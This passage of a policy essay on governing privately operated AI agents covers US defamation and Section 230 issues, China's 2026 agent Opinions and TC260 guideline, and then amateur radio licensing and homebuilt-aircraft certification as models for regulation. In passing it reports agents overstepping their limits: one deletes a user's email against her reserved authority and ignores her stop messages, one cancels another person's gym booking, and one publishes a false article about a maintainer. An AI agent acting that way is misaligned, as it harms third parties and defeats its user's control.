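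How much fault the victim must prove depends on whether they are a public figure. A private person generally has to show only that the publisher was negligent, and letting a model publish articles about real people without anyone reading them first looks negligent. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. A court might treat a prominent software maintainer as a public figure in a dispute about their project.

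Actual malice is hard to apply to unsupervised agents because it depends on what a person was thinking. An operator who never read the article had no doubts about it, so malice may be harder to prove the less an operator supervises. But the Supreme Court has treated deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of malice, so operators can't always rely on not having read the article. An operator who learns of the falsehoods and leaves the article online also has a weaker excuse than one who never knew.

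Someone harmed by what an agent publishes can rarely sue the website instead of the operator, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects sites such as GitHub from most claims over material that someone else supplied. An operator would find it hard to use the same defence, since it requires another "person or entity" to have supplied the material, and an agent is probably neither. The operator might argue that the model provider supplied it, but that argument is untested for agents that publish on their own.

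The victim may not know whom to sue. US courts allow a claim against an unnamed "John Doe", and the claimant can then ask the court to order GitHub or an email company to hand over account records. Because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, many courts first require evidence that the claim is sound, as Delaware's Supreme Court did in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). The records may lead only to a disposable email address and a rented server, in which case the claimant needs another order, possibly in another country. Many states also allow only one year to sue for defamation.

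Shambaugh learned how MJ Rathbun had been set up only because its operator chose to tell him. Without the operator's cooperation, a claimant may lack evidence as well as a name, because negligence and defamation claims both depend on what the operator told the agent and what the operator read, and the operator holds those messages. A determined claimant with money could sometimes overcome these obstacles, but few people would pay lawyers for months to pursue a stranger who may have no assets. Neither claim therefore offers most victims of an anonymous operator a practical remedy.

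### China's Opinions and its guide for OpenClaw-type agents

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the two central bodies for economic planning and for industry issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation. Most of the Opinions' 38 paragraphs promote agents in settings from factories to courts, and ten deal with safety and governance.

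Paragraph 6 distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make autonomously. Users keep the right to know about autonomous actions and the final say over them, and agents must not exceed their authorisation. The paragraph does not assign specific decisions to these classes, so it leaves for later the questions Geopolitechs raises about whether an agent may make payments, delete files or email customers.

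The classes in paragraph 6 would help with some failures but not others. They fit Summer Yue's case well, because she had reserved the decision to delete email for herself and her agent exceeded its authorisation. The gym booking is different because the place belonged to another customer, and Bird had no right to authorise cancelling it. The paragraph does require decisions to respect law and social morality, but its classes divide power only between a user and an agent, leaving out other people affected by the agent's decisions.

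Paragraph 11 also separates agents by where they are used. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and to use filing requirements, testing and product recalls. Agents for everyday entertainment and office work are governed more lightly, through self-assessment, reporting, platform governance and industry self-regulation. A personal assistant on a home computer almost certainly belongs in the lighter group. But someone running free software with an open-weight model may not belong to an industry or use a platform, so industry self-regulation and platform governance may not reach them.

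Commentators describe the document's legal force differently. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it "implementation guidelines". Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls it only "high-level opinions" that prepare for a framework. The lawyer Sarah Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, describes agents as part of a shift towards "more detailed, operational and risk-based rules".

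The text supports the weaker reading. It has no penalties or date of entry into force, and it mostly uses verbs such as "explore", "encourage", "guide" and "improve". Even the firmest passage, on sensitive sectors, directs regulators to act "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so any power to punish has to come from another legal source. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal rules can create penalties, and this document is a set of opinions. Officials will still treat it as an instruction, and companies would be unwise to ignore it, but it creates no duty that anyone could enforce directly against an individual.

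In March, during the OpenClaw craze, China's computer emergency response centre and a cybersecurity association published more practical advice for individual users, businesses, cloud services and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). They advised ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a virtual machine, according to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*. That protects the operator's own files but does little for other people, as in the case of MJ Rathbun, which also ran on an isolated virtual machine.

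The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, then drafted a guide to deploying and using "openclaw-type intelligent agents". Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* gives the consultation period as 31 March to 15 April 2026, which is short for a document that concerns so many private users. On 1 July the committee released what appears to be the final version, with nearly the same title but without the reference to OpenClaw.

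USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes the guideline as helping individuals and organisations assess, deploy, operate and decommission agents securely. The guideline is right to cover decommissioning, given that the agent MJ Rathbun kept running for six days after its article appeared. As a practice guideline, it ranks below China's mandatory standards, and ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

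### No check beforehand, and no name attached

These rules don't require an ordinary private operator to pass a test, notify anyone or complete a trial period before connecting an agent to email and payments. The EU's pre-release assessments apply to providers of high-risk systems, and China's filing and testing requirements apply to sensitive sectors. US tort law can encourage people to take care in advance, but mainly those who expect a victim to find them.

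Existing forms of disclosure don't solve the separate problem of identifying the operator. Under Article 50 of the EU's Act, a person may learn that a message came from a machine without learning whose machine it was. The label that Amazon wanted from Perplexity would have identified the software but not the customer using it. China comes closer. Its Cybersecurity Law requires internet and phone companies to check their customers' real identities, so the police can often trace an account to a person, though a stranger who receives an agent's message can't. Paragraph 4 of the Opinions proposes exploring registration platforms for agents, with information on developers, deployment methods, interface protocols and compliance certificates, but it doesn't mention the operator.

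## How does amateur radio decide who may transmit, and within what limits?

Amateur radio operators must pass a test before they first transmit, and they must identify themselves in their transmissions. The law requires neither for privately run agents. Both rules exist because amateurs share their frequencies. When two nearby stations transmit on the same frequency at once, listeners may understand neither. Shortwave signals also bounce off the upper atmosphere, so the listeners affected may be on another continent.

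On many other bands, regulators avoid this problem by giving one user, such as a phone company, the exclusive right to a frequency, but no amateur has such a right. *Polycentric Governance in the US Amateur-Radio Community*, by Bustamante, Gomez and colleagues, calls the amateur bands "unassigned spectrum", meaning that the government sets them aside for a kind of use without assigning any part to a particular user. The paper treats the bands as a commons, a resource that many people share and any of them can spoil. Since no owner can remove a bad user, the law controls who may transmit in the first place.

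### From the 1912 law to the end of Morse

Congress passed the first licensing law in August 1912, four months after the Titanic sank. Amateurs had interfered with naval and commercial messages for years, and some newspapers blamed them for false reports about the ship. The law limited private stations to one kilowatt of power and to wavelengths of 200 metres or less, which most experts thought nearly useless. It gave officials little discretion to refuse licences. The Radio Act of 1927 and the Communications Act of 1934 gave them more, and the 1934 Act created the FCC.

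In 1968 the FCC began reserving parts of the shortwave bands for people who had passed harder exams. This policy, known as incentive licensing, was meant to keep amateurs learning. Holders of the General licence lost frequencies they had used for years and had to pass another exam to get them back, which many resented.

By the late 1990s the US had six classes of licence, five written tests and three Morse tests. The FCC (2000) cut these to three classes, three written tests and one Morse test, which it kept because international rules still required Morse from anyone operating on shortwave. Governments dropped that requirement in 2003, and the FCC ended the last Morse test in 2007.

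The FCC received more than 3,500 comments on that final step, according to Bustamante and colleagues. Defenders of the test argued that Morse gets through when voice does not, and that weeks of practice kept out people who weren't serious. Opponents thought it kept out capable engineers over a skill that hardly any other radio service still used. Bustamante and colleagues write that the change had significant implications for the quality of amateur radio, but they give no measurement and concede that one would be difficult. The number of licensees did grow, by nearly 87,000 over the decade to the end of 2016, according to the American Radio Relay League's *Another Outstanding Year for Amateur Radio Licensing*.

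### Technician, General and Amateur Extra

A newcomer today starts with the Technician licence and can move up to General and then Amateur Extra. The exams and privileges in the table come from eCFR's *Part 97—Amateur Radio Service*, the federal regulations that govern the hobby. The licence counts are for 10 April 2026 and come from ARRL's *FCC License Counts* (2026).

| Licence | Exam, in addition to any lower ones | Pass mark | Frequencies | Licences |
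|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 35 questions | 26 | All amateur bands above 50 MHz, and parts of four shortwave bands | 361,436 |
| General | 35 questions | 26 | Some of every amateur band | 184,911 |
| Amateur Extra | 50 questions | 37 | Every amateur frequency | 157,889 |

The Technician exam has six questions on FCC rules, three on operating procedures and three on electrical safety. Most of the rest cover circuits, equipment and the behaviour of radio waves. The General exam adds more on shortwave, and the Extra exam covers electronics in more depth. All three are multiple choice, and none requires the candidate to operate a radio.

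The licence ladder limits the area a beginner's mistakes can affect. Signals above 50 MHz usually fade not far beyond the horizon, so a Technician who transmits badly there mostly affects people nearby. On shortwave, where signals can travel around the world, Technicians have only narrow segments and a limit of 200 watts. On three of their four shortwave bands they may use only Morse, although no licence requires a Morse test any more.

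The step from General to Extra adds fewer privileges. On the popular 20-metre band, a General licensee may use 250 of the 350 kilohertz, and an Extra licensee may use all 350. The additional 100 kilohertz is more a reward for study than a safety measure, since both classes may transmit at the same power.

There were 735,304 licences in April 2026, including those in two classes that the FCC no longer issues. This was slightly fewer than at the end of 2017. Bustamante and colleagues give 776,182 for August 2022, but that figure may not be comparable with the 2026 one. According to *Amateur Radio Data*, a site that compiles licence statistics, different ways of selecting records from the FCC's files produce different totals. The number of people on the air is lower, because a licence normally lasts ten years whether or not its holder still owns a radio.

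### How volunteers run the exams

The FCC used to give the exams itself. Congress then authorised it to use volunteers, and the FCC adopted rules for them in 1983, according to ARRL's *FCC Invites Comments on Expanding the Number of Volunteer Examiner Coordinators* (2021).

At least three volunteer examiners must run each exam. Each must be an adult with a sufficiently advanced licence that the FCC has never suspended or revoked. They may not examine relatives or take payment beyond their expenses. They watch the candidates throughout, mark the answers and certify the result together, and each is accountable for it. A coordinating organisation accredits the examiners, checks their paperwork and sends the results to the FCC. The FCC can order anyone to resit the exam, and can cancel their licence if they fail or don't turn up.

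Fourteen organisations coordinated the exams when the FCC (2021) asked whether to authorise more. ARRL (2021) opposed this because exams had remained widely available except for a couple of months early in the pandemic. ARRL runs the largest of the 14 and had an interest in keeping out competitors, but its figures suggest that the volunteers coped well.

ARRL's *More than 30,000 New Ham Licensees and 7,000 Amateur Radio Exam Sessions* (2018) reports that about 35,350 candidates attended ARRL sessions in 2017, or roughly five per session. With three examiners at each of the 7,000 sessions, volunteers filled at least 21,000 shifts that year. ARRL's *US Amateur Radio Population Grows Slightly in 2018* reports 7,035 sessions and 31,576 new licences for the following year. At that pace, volunteers examine more than 300,000 people in a decade at very little cost to the government. The FCC wrote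 in 1997 that volunteers were giving over 100,000 test elements a year. That total looks larger because there were more tests to take then, and one candidate could take several.

Published question pools make the examiners' work much easier. The coordinators must maintain a pool for each exam with at least ten times as many questions as the exam uses, and publish it in advance. The current Technician pool has 409 questions and came into use on 1 July 2026, according to ARRL's *New Technician Question Pool Takes Effect July 1* (2026). A committee of volunteers revises each pool every four years. In the latest Technician revision, it added 27 questions, removed 30 and modified about 155, according to ARRL's *New Technician Class Question Pool Released*. *2026-2030 Technician Question Pool Public Release* (2025), from the coordinators' association NCVEC, places the questions in the public domain,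 so anyone can use them to build a free study site.

The candidate also pays little. HamStudy (2025), a site for finding exams, listed a video exam session for $15, or $5 for people under 18. The FCC charges another $35 for the licence. ARRL's *FCC Increases Amateur Application Fees for Inflation* (2026) reports that this fee will rise to $45 under an order of 3 December, but the FCC has not yet set the date of the increase.

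Publishing the pool weakens the exam because candidates can memorise the answers. With four possible answers per question, someone who knows 23 of the 35 Technician answers and guesses the others will score 26 on average. A petitioner, Mancuso, asked the FCC to require larger pools, arguing that a growing number of licensees lacked the knowledge their licence class implied. ARRL's *FCC Denies Petition to Increase Size of Amateur Radio Question Pools* reports that the FCC found no data behind this claim and pointed out that the coordinators could already add questions. Most people who study can pass the exam. A ten-year-old in Arizona passed it in August 2026, according to ARRL's *10-Year-Old Receives Ham License and More* (2026), although he belonged to a youth radio club and may have been better prepared than many adults.

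### What a licensed operator may do

Amateurs have unusual freedom to build and modify their equipment. Their transmitters generally don't need the approval that other radio products require, according to the FCC's *Amateur Radio Service* page. The rules instead limit the signals amateurs transmit and make the operator responsible for staying within those limits.

Amateurs may generally transmit with up to 1,500 watts, but must use no more power than they need for the conversation. Some bands have much lower limits. In a segment of the 60-metre band, which amateurs share with government stations, an amateur station may radiate only about 9 watts. A transmitter's stray signals on other frequencies must also be very weak. For a shortwave transmitter installed since 2003, each must be at least 43 decibels below the main signal, or about one 20,000th of its power.

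Amateurs must stay inside their bands and, on many of them, give priority to other users. In the 70-centimetre band, for example, they must not disturb government radar and must accept any interference from it. If a station disrupts broadcast reception on good receivers nearby, its owner must stay off the frequency that causes the problem between 8 and 10:30 in the evening, and for a few more hours on Sundays.

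Amateurs may not transmit for pay or on behalf of an employer, with narrow exceptions such as teaching a class or taking part in a disaster drill. Without this ban, a taxi company could have one employee pass the exam and then dispatch its cabs over the amateur bands for free. The rules also prohibit broadcasting to the public, deceptive messages and, with a few exceptions, codes that hide a message's meaning. The restriction on codes lets other amateurs hear when someone breaks the rules.

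Every station must transmit its call sign at the end of each communication and at least every ten minutes during one. Anyone can look up the call sign in the FCC's public database to find out who holds the licence. The holder must keep a mailing address and a working email address on file, and may lose the licence if the FCC's messages come back undelivered. Scott Shambaugh had far less information than this when MJ Rathbun's article appeared. But call signs identify only people who use them honestly. If a pirate omits the call sign or gives somebody else's, someone has to locate the transmitter to find out who is responsible.

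The control operator is normally the licensee. If the licensee appoints someone else, both are equally responsible for operating the station properly. An unlicensed person may speak over the radio only while the control operator is present and supervising continuously. For anything the rules don't mention, Part 97 requires "good engineering and good amateur practice", which lets the FCC hold operators to standards that amateurs developed among themselves.

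### Stations that run unattended

Amateur radio comes closest to governing an agent in its rules for unattended stations. Part 97 describes three ways of controlling a station. Under local control, the operator works the equipment directly. Under remote control, the operator works it through a link such as the internet. Under automatic control, devices and procedures keep the station within the rules while nobody is at the controls. Any station may use local or remote control, but only the kinds of station that the rules specify may use automatic control.

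Amateur radio rules allow repeaters to run unattended. Repeaters receive a weak signal and retransmit it more strongly, so that people with small radios can talk across a city. The rules also allow this for auxiliary stations, which link amateur stations, and for beacons, which transmit a steady signal so that others can judge how well radio waves are travelling. Each kind has its own frequencies. A beacon is also limited to 100 watts and may run unattended only on certain frequencies.

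Stations that exchange data, such as those that relay email, may run unattended anywhere data is allowed on the bands above 50 MHz. On shortwave, they may start a transmission on their own only in nine narrow segments. Two of these are in the 20-metre band and cover 16 of its 350 kilohertz. On nearly all the other shortwave frequencies open to data, an unattended station may only answer a station that a person is controlling, and its signal must be narrow. Two unattended stations therefore can't keep calling each other across the whole band.

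An OpenClaw agent that replies to its operator's message resembles a station that only answers. If the agent wakes itself every 30 minutes and writes to strangers, it resembles a station that starts transmitting by itself, which would have to stay in the reserved segments on shortwave.

The arrangements for stopping a station depend on its type:

- If an FCC regional director reports that an automatically controlled station is transmitting improperly or causing harmful interference, automatic control must end. It may not resume without the director's approval, although a person may still operate the station by hand.
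- A beacon in the same position must stop transmitting altogether.
- An amateur satellite must be built so that a command from the ground can silence it whenever the FCC orders.
- A station on the ground that its operator commands over a link must limit its transmission to three minutes if the link fails. It must also have protection against unauthorised use, and a label giving the name, address and telephone number of its licensee.

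The three-minute limit is the most useful of these as a model because it does not depend on anyone noticing the problem. When Summer Yue's messages failed to stop her agent from deleting email, she had to run to the computer. A comparable limit would have halted the agent after a set time without contact from her, although the agent might still have deleted a good deal in three minutes.

A person remains responsible for a station even when nobody is present. The control operator must ensure proper operation "regardless of the type of control", so MJ Rathbun's operator could not have answered a complaint on the amateur bands by saying that the station had been running itself. One sensible exception is that the control operator of a repeater isn't accountable for unlawful messages that it passes on inadvertently. In systems that forward messages from station to station, the person who originated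 a message is primarily accountable for it. The first station to forward it must either verify which station it came from or accept accountability for any violation, so a message can't easily enter the system without somebody being accountable for it. Operators further along must stop forwarding unlawful messages once they know about them.

These rules suit machines that do much the same thing every time. A repeater's owner can test it, set its frequency and power, and be fairly confident about what it will transmit next month. An agent's operator can't be nearly as confident, because the model may take different steps next time.

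### Rules built into the equipment

A Wi-Fi router is also a radio transmitter, but its owner needs no licence or exam. It falls under Part 15 of the FCC's rules, under which the manufacturer does nearly all the work of compliance. Before selling such a device, the manufacturer must either declare that it meets the technical standards or have an independent body test it, depending on the type of device, according to *regulating radiation* (2022), an issue of the technology history newsletter Computers Are Bad. The owner must still accept interference from others and cause no harmful interference, but the manufacturer has already set the frequencies and limited the power. Some routers also detect radar and change frequency to avoid it.

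Testing devices and testing operators suit different levels of risk. Wi-Fi devices are mostly limited to about one watt, while an amateur may use up to 1,500. An amateur may also rebuild the transmitter, which would make a manufacturer's test worthless, so the FCC tests the person instead. Bustamante and colleagues note that an amateur has to know the rules that are already built into a Wi-Fi device.

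Built-in compliance works even for people who never read the rules, but only as long as they don't modify the equipment. Computers Are Bad points out that a router's owner can make it noncompliant by fitting a more powerful antenna. Part 15 also lets hobbyists build up to five devices for their own use without having them tested, provided they follow good engineering practice and don't market them.

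The FCC also regulates amateur radio equipment where licensing the user was not enough. Manufacturers must get FCC certification for the amplifiers they sell to amateurs, and the amplifiers must not amplify signals between 26 and 28 MHz, the range that includes Citizens Band. The FCC must refuse certification if a buyer could easily modify the amplifier to work in that range. An amateur who builds an amplifier at home doesn't need certification for it.

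Most privately run agents currently have a mixture of the two. The model provider builds some restraint into the model, much as a manufacturer builds limits into a router, but the operator can change the instructions and permissions around it, and can also retrain the model if its weights are open. A test of the original product proves less the more of the system the operator can change.

### Do exams make people behave?

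The FCC rarely punishes amateurs. Bustamante and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which amateur radio accounted for only 0.1% of the actions of the FCC's Enforcement Bureau. This is weak evidence that the exam prevents violations. The figure counts actions rather than violations, and it may be low partly because amateurs have to compete with commercial interests for the Bureau's attention.

The exam could explain only part of any good conduct. Bustamante and colleagues count nine of the 35 Technician questions as concerning formal or informal rules of behaviour. The pass mark allows nine mistakes, so a candidate could get all nine wrong and still qualify. Licence holders don't have to retake the exam to renew. The worst behaviour, such as deliberately jamming other people's conversations, doesn't come from ignorance of the rules.

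Alternatively, exams may select people who would have behaved well anyway. Someone who spends evenings studying circuit diagrams to talk to strangers by radio probably cares about the hobby already. If so, making the exams easier should have let in less committed people and led to worse conduct.

The end of the Morse test in 2007 is only weak evidence against the selection theory. The number of licences grew over the following decade, and the FCC saw no evidence for Mancuso's claim that licensees knew too little. But that claim was about knowledge rather than conduct, and Technicians had not needed Morse since 1991, so the 2007 change mainly helped existing licensees move up to a higher class.

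Citizens Band mainly required registration and was notoriously congested in the 1970s, but comparing its users with amateurs doesn't settle the question either, because the two groups wanted different things from their radios. A better test would compare people who just passed the exam, with a score of 26, with people who just failed, with a score of 25, since the two groups are otherwise nearly identical. That comparison is hard to make because people who fail can't legally transmit, and many of them soon retake the exam.

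A licence may also improve conduct by giving the operator a public name on the air and something to lose. This effect doesn't depend on the exam teaching applicants anything or screening any of them out. Bustamante and colleagues describe the licence as a form of membership, in which the holder receives the right to transmit and accepts the community's terms.

Most likely, exams prevent honest mistakes, such as transmitting outside the band, while selection and the fear of losing a licence do more to discourage deliberate misconduct. A compulsory course for agent operators would therefore do little to stop malicious ones unless other people could also identify them and take away their access.

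## How can an aircraft built at home be flown legally?

US law deals with a homebuilt aircraft separately from its pilot because an exam can show that the pilot knows the rules, but not whether the wings will stay on. The FAA inspects each aircraft after the builder finishes it, but never approves the design.

Suppose a schoolteacher in Kansas buys a kit for a two-seat aeroplane. She will probably spend more than a thousand hours building it. Before she can take a friend flying, she has to prove that amateurs did most of the work, register the aircraft, get it through an inspection and complete a period of test flying.

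### The 51 per cent rule

Under eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*, amateurs must have done the "major portion" of the work on a homebuilt. The FAA interprets this as more than half of the fabrication and assembly, so builders call it the 51 per cent rule. The Experimental Aircraft Association's *FAA 51% Rule* describes it as 51% of the parts and 51% of the assembly, which is slightly stricter because the FAA adds the two kinds of work together.

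The rule counts work rather than money, so the teacher may buy the engine, propeller, wheels and instruments, and pay someone to paint the aircraft. The FAA's *Certification and Operation of Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2009), a guide for builders, gives examples for the tasks that do count. If the kit's manufacturer has done 40% of the work, she can pay a workshop to do up to another 9%, but if it has done 49%, she can't pay anyone to do more. A paid instructor may show her how to rivet a part, but she gets credit only for the riveting she does herself. Unpaid help from another builder isn't commercial assistance. If she sells the project half finished, the buyer can count her work towards the total.

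The rule exists mainly to stop manufacturers from using an exemption meant for hobbyists. A company that sells complete aeroplanes normally has to show that they meet design and production standards, which is expensive. Without a limit on paid work, it could avoid this by delivering an almost finished aircraft and leaving the customer to attach the tail. The FAA has closed some similar loopholes. Under a policy dating from 1952, an owner can't rebuild a factory-made aeroplane and have it certificated as amateur-built. A company's prototype for a kit doesn't qualify either, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*, a public draft of an order to inspectors issued in 2026.

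The rule does little for safety directly, since a professional would often make a better wing than a first-time builder. But the builder gets to know the aircraft in detail before flying it, and the labour involved keeps the number of homebuilts down.

The FAA evaluates kits and lists those that leave enough work for an amateur, so customers don't have to do the calculation themselves. Its instructions to the evaluation team explain that the FAA does not certify, approve or recommend kits, though buyers could easily misread the list as doing so. A listed kit can therefore still produce an aircraft that handles badly.

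### The number on the side and the inspection

The teacher must register the aircraft before the FAA will certify it. She submits the kit's bill of sale and a statement that she built and owns the aircraft, and receives a registration number beginning with N. She has to paint the number on the aircraft or attach it just as permanently. The characters are usually three inches high, but must be 12 inches if the aircraft cruises faster than 180 knots. A fireproof plate on the outside must give the builder's name, not the kit company's, and the word "experimental" must appear near each entrance.

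An aircraft's registration number and identification plate are harder to evade than a radio call sign, which a dishonest operator can leave out. The number stays on the aircraft whatever the pilot intends, and the plate should survive a crash.

An FAA inspector, or a private person authorised by the FAA who charges a fee, then examines the finished aircraft. With the covers and panels open, the inspector checks the markings, workmanship and general condition. But much of the structure is hidden by then, and the FAA doesn't normally visit during construction, so the inspector has to rely on the builder's log. The log should show who did each job, when and how, preferably with photographs. The FAA recommends that builders ask mechanics or EAA's volunteer counsellors to look at parts before closing them up.

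The draft order also requires the owner to have weighed the aircraft and inspected it against an approved checklist. No licensed mechanic has to sign for that inspection. The applicant has the burden of proof throughout, so an inspector who finds the evidence insufficient can pause the process until the builder provides more.

The resulting certificate means that the inspector found the aircraft in a condition for safe operation, not that the design is sound. The FAA considers it impractical to write design standards for everything amateurs might build, and it doesn't require changes to a design before certification. It will refuse to certify an aircraft with a dangerous defect that the inspector can see. But if a builder has designed her own wing, no FAA engineer has to calculate how much load it can carry.

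The certificate is valid only while the pilot complies with the operating limitations attached to it. These limitations must be on board for every flight, and they come in two sets, one for Phase I and one for Phase II.

### Phase I: proving the aircraft

During Phase I, the teacher must show that the aircraft is controllable at all its normal speeds and in every manoeuvre she expects to perform, and that it has no hazardous characteristics. She may not carry passengers or receive flying lessons in it. If a test needs another crew member, she must ask in advance, and the FAA will write the exception into the limitations. For jobs such as noting readings, the FAA suggests using a tape or video recorder instead of a person.

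The rules on where test flights may take place changed in 2026. Previously, the FAA assigned each aircraft a test area, usually within 25 miles of its home airport. The wording in use shortly before the change, given in an FAA memo, restricted the aircraft to daylight and good visibility and left blanks for the minimum hours, the boundaries of the area and the airports the pilot could use.

The FAA no longer automatically assigns a specific flight test area, according to EAA's *FAA Issues Order 8130.2M* (2026). A builder may now test an aircraft anywhere in the country that satisfies eCFR's *Flight test areas*, which limits flight tests to open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. Another regulation still refers to an area assigned by the FAA, and the new wording seems to satisfy it by assigning all suitable areas at once. The FAA can still assign a specific area if safety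 requires it.

The change lets the builder make a decision that an inspector used to make or at least review. The rule doesn't define "sparsely populated" or "light", and a builder who wants to fly from the nearest airport has a reason to interpret them loosely. EAA warned its members that airports surrounded by dense housing may be unsuitable, and that whether such flexible wording survives depends on how responsibly members use it.

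### Hours or tasks

The minimum test time depends on the engine and propeller. If the FAA has approved them as a combination and nobody has altered them, the teacher must fly for 25 hours. Otherwise she must fly for 40, as she would with a converted car engine. Gliders and balloons need 10 hours, including five take-offs and landings. The longer period gives faults in an unproven engine more time to appear. This is a crude measure of uncertainty, though, because an aircraft with a radically new wing and an approved engine still starts with 25 hours, although the FAA can require more.

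A minimum number of hours doesn't guarantee much testing either, because a builder can spend most of them flying straight and level in good weather. Since 2023 the FAA has therefore offered an alternative, set out in its *Amateur-Built Aircraft and Ultralight Flight Testing Handbook* (2023), in which Phase I ends once the builder has completed a list of test tasks. The programme has 17 tasks, according to AviationPros' *EAA Advocacy Effort Results in New Option for Task-Based Phase I Flight* (2023). The builder records the results, such as stalling speeds and rates of climb, and uses them to write an operating handbook for the aircraft.

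AVweb, an aviation news site, quotes the FAA's view that this option provides "at least the same level of safety and reliability" as the hourly minimum. That is plausible for handling problems, because the tasks make the pilot explore the speeds and loads at which they appear. It is less plausible for faults that develop with wear. A fuel hose that rubs through after 30 hours would probably be found in a 40-hour programme, but not if the tasks took only 20 hours. The handbook is a clear advantage, since homebuilts don't otherwise need one and a later owner may know nothing about how the aircraft behaves.

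### A second pilot

The ban on passengers keeps unneeded people out of an unproven aircraft, but for a long time it also excluded people who could have helped. A builder might have flown very little during the years of construction and then had to fly an unfamiliar aircraft alone.

The FAA's *Additional Pilot Program for Phase I Flight Test* (2014) created an exception that lets builders of aircraft from commercially produced kits bring a qualified additional pilot on test flights. The programme also includes testing of the engine installation. Builders can still test alone. EAA's *Additional Pilot Program* explains that accidents had been concentrated in the first eight hours of testing, mainly because pilots lost control. EAA believes the programme has helped reduce fatal accidents, although builders who choose to take a second pilot may also be more careful in other ways.

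The exception puts a second person at risk to make an accident less likely. That seems reasonable when the second person is a pilot who understands the danger and can take over the controls, but the same reasoning wouldn't justify taking a curious neighbour.

### Phase II, and going back to Phase I

Phase I normally ends without another visit from the FAA. The teacher writes in the aircraft's logbook that she has completed the tests and that the aircraft meets the requirements, and Phase II begins. The FAA relies heavily on her honesty here, but she is the person most likely to be killed if the entry is false.

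The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification for Amateur-Built Aircraft* describes the Phase II limitations as "more liberal". The teacher can now leave the test area and take her friend along. With suitable equipment and qualifications, she can also fly at night or in cloud. The aircraft needs a condition inspection every year to confirm that it is still safe to operate.

If a homebuilt aircraft has more than one seat, a placard in the cabin must inform passengers that amateurs built it and that it "does not comply with Federal safety regulations for standard aircraft". The pilot must also tell each passenger that the aircraft is experimental. Neither rule requires telling passengers how much more dangerous the aircraft might be than a standard one.

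Commercial use is tightly limited. The regulation reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates* prohibits carrying people or property for pay in operations that require an air carrier's certificate, and in several other kinds of paid flying. Some flight training is exempt. The teacher therefore can't use her aeroplane as an air taxi. The restriction protects customers, who would know less about the aircraft than a friend does. It also reduces the risk to everyone else, because a private owner flies far fewer hours than a business would.

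An aircraft in Phase II may also have to return to Phase I. Suppose the teacher replaces her propeller with a different type after three years. If the change is major, meaning roughly that it could noticeably affect the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability or handling, her earlier tests are no longer sufficient. Under the draft order, she has to notify the FAA, wait for a written response and put the aircraft back into Phase I for at least five hours of testing. She can't carry passengers during this phase.

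An owner who changes the seat covers wouldn't have to test the aircraft again. In less clear cases, she often has to decide whether a change is major, and calling it minor saves her some trouble. The principle is still strong, because permission to fly applies to the configuration she tested.

### Pilot, machine and operation

Even after the aircraft passes inspection, the teacher needs a pilot's licence to fly it. Americans call this a certificate, and building an aeroplane doesn't count towards one. Without a licence, she can still finish the aircraft and ask a qualified friend to test it. The restrictions on the aircraft apply however experienced the pilot is, so even an airline captain with 20,000 hours can't take passengers in a homebuilt that is still in Phase I.

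The FAA thus controls the pilot, the machine and the operation separately, and it can be strict about one while relaxing another. Each category of aircraft strikes the balance differently:

| Category | Pilot | Machine | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralight | No certificate | No certificate or registration, but strict limits on weight, fuel and speed | One person, for recreation, in daylight and away from congested areas |
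| Homebuilt | Certificate required | Inspection of the finished aircraft, with no design approval | Testing first, then passengers but little commercial use |
| Factory-built light-sport aircraft | Certificate required | Manufacturer declares that it meets accepted industry standards | Personal flying, training and some other paid work |
| Standard factory-built aircraft | Certificate required | FAA approves the design | Can carry paying passengers if the operator has the further approvals |

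Ultralights face the fewest rules. A powered ultralight must weigh less than 254 pounds empty, excluding floats and safety equipment, hold no more than five US gallons of fuel and fly no faster than 55 knots. Anyone may fly one without a licence, and the FAA doesn't inspect it. The pilot must give way to other aircraft and may not fly over the congested parts of a town or over an open-air crowd.

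This light regulation works by limiting the damage an aircraft can do. A 250-pound machine carrying one person at 55 knots can still kill someone, but it can't do as much damage as a loaded four-seater. If the machine exceeds any of the limits, for example because the owner adds a second seat, it is no longer an ultralight. It then needs registration and a certificate, and its pilot needs a licence.

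### What MOSAIC changed

In 2025, the FAA moved the boundary between homebuilt and factory-built aircraft when it adopted the Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification, or MOSAIC. According to the FAA's summary, most of the reform took effect on 22 October 2025 and the rest on 24 July 2026. It mainly concerns light-sport aircraft, a category the FAA created in 2004 for small, simple machines. Instead of obtaining full approval for the design, manufacturers declare that the aircraft meet industry standards the FAA has accepted.

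The old rules limited most light-sport aeroplanes to 1,320 pounds and two seats. MOSAIC dropped the weight limit and relies mainly on stalling speed, the slowest speed at which the wings can hold the aircraft up. The light-sport category can now include much heavier aeroplanes with up to four seats. Sport pilots, whose licence requires less training than a private pilot's, may fly a wider range of aircraft, including many homebuilts, but they may still carry only one passenger.

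This makes buying more attractive for someone like the teacher. AVweb's *MOSAIC Is Here* describes a new choice between building and buying, because manufacturers can now sell a wider range of capable aircraft without the cost of full certification. People who enjoy the work will still build, but those who built mainly because a new factory aircraft was too expensive have less reason to.

A light-sport kit is an intermediate option. The 51 per cent rule does not apply to it, so a customer can pay professionals to do all the assembly. However, the kit must match a model that already has a light-sport certificate, and the builder must follow the manufacturer's instructions. Under the FAA's draft order, any change made before the aircraft gets its own certificate needs the manufacturer's written approval. An ordinary homebuilder is completely free to change the design but can use only limited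 paid help. The FAA allowed light-sport kits before MOSAIC, but MOSAIC's wider light-sport category makes them relevant to many more aircraft.

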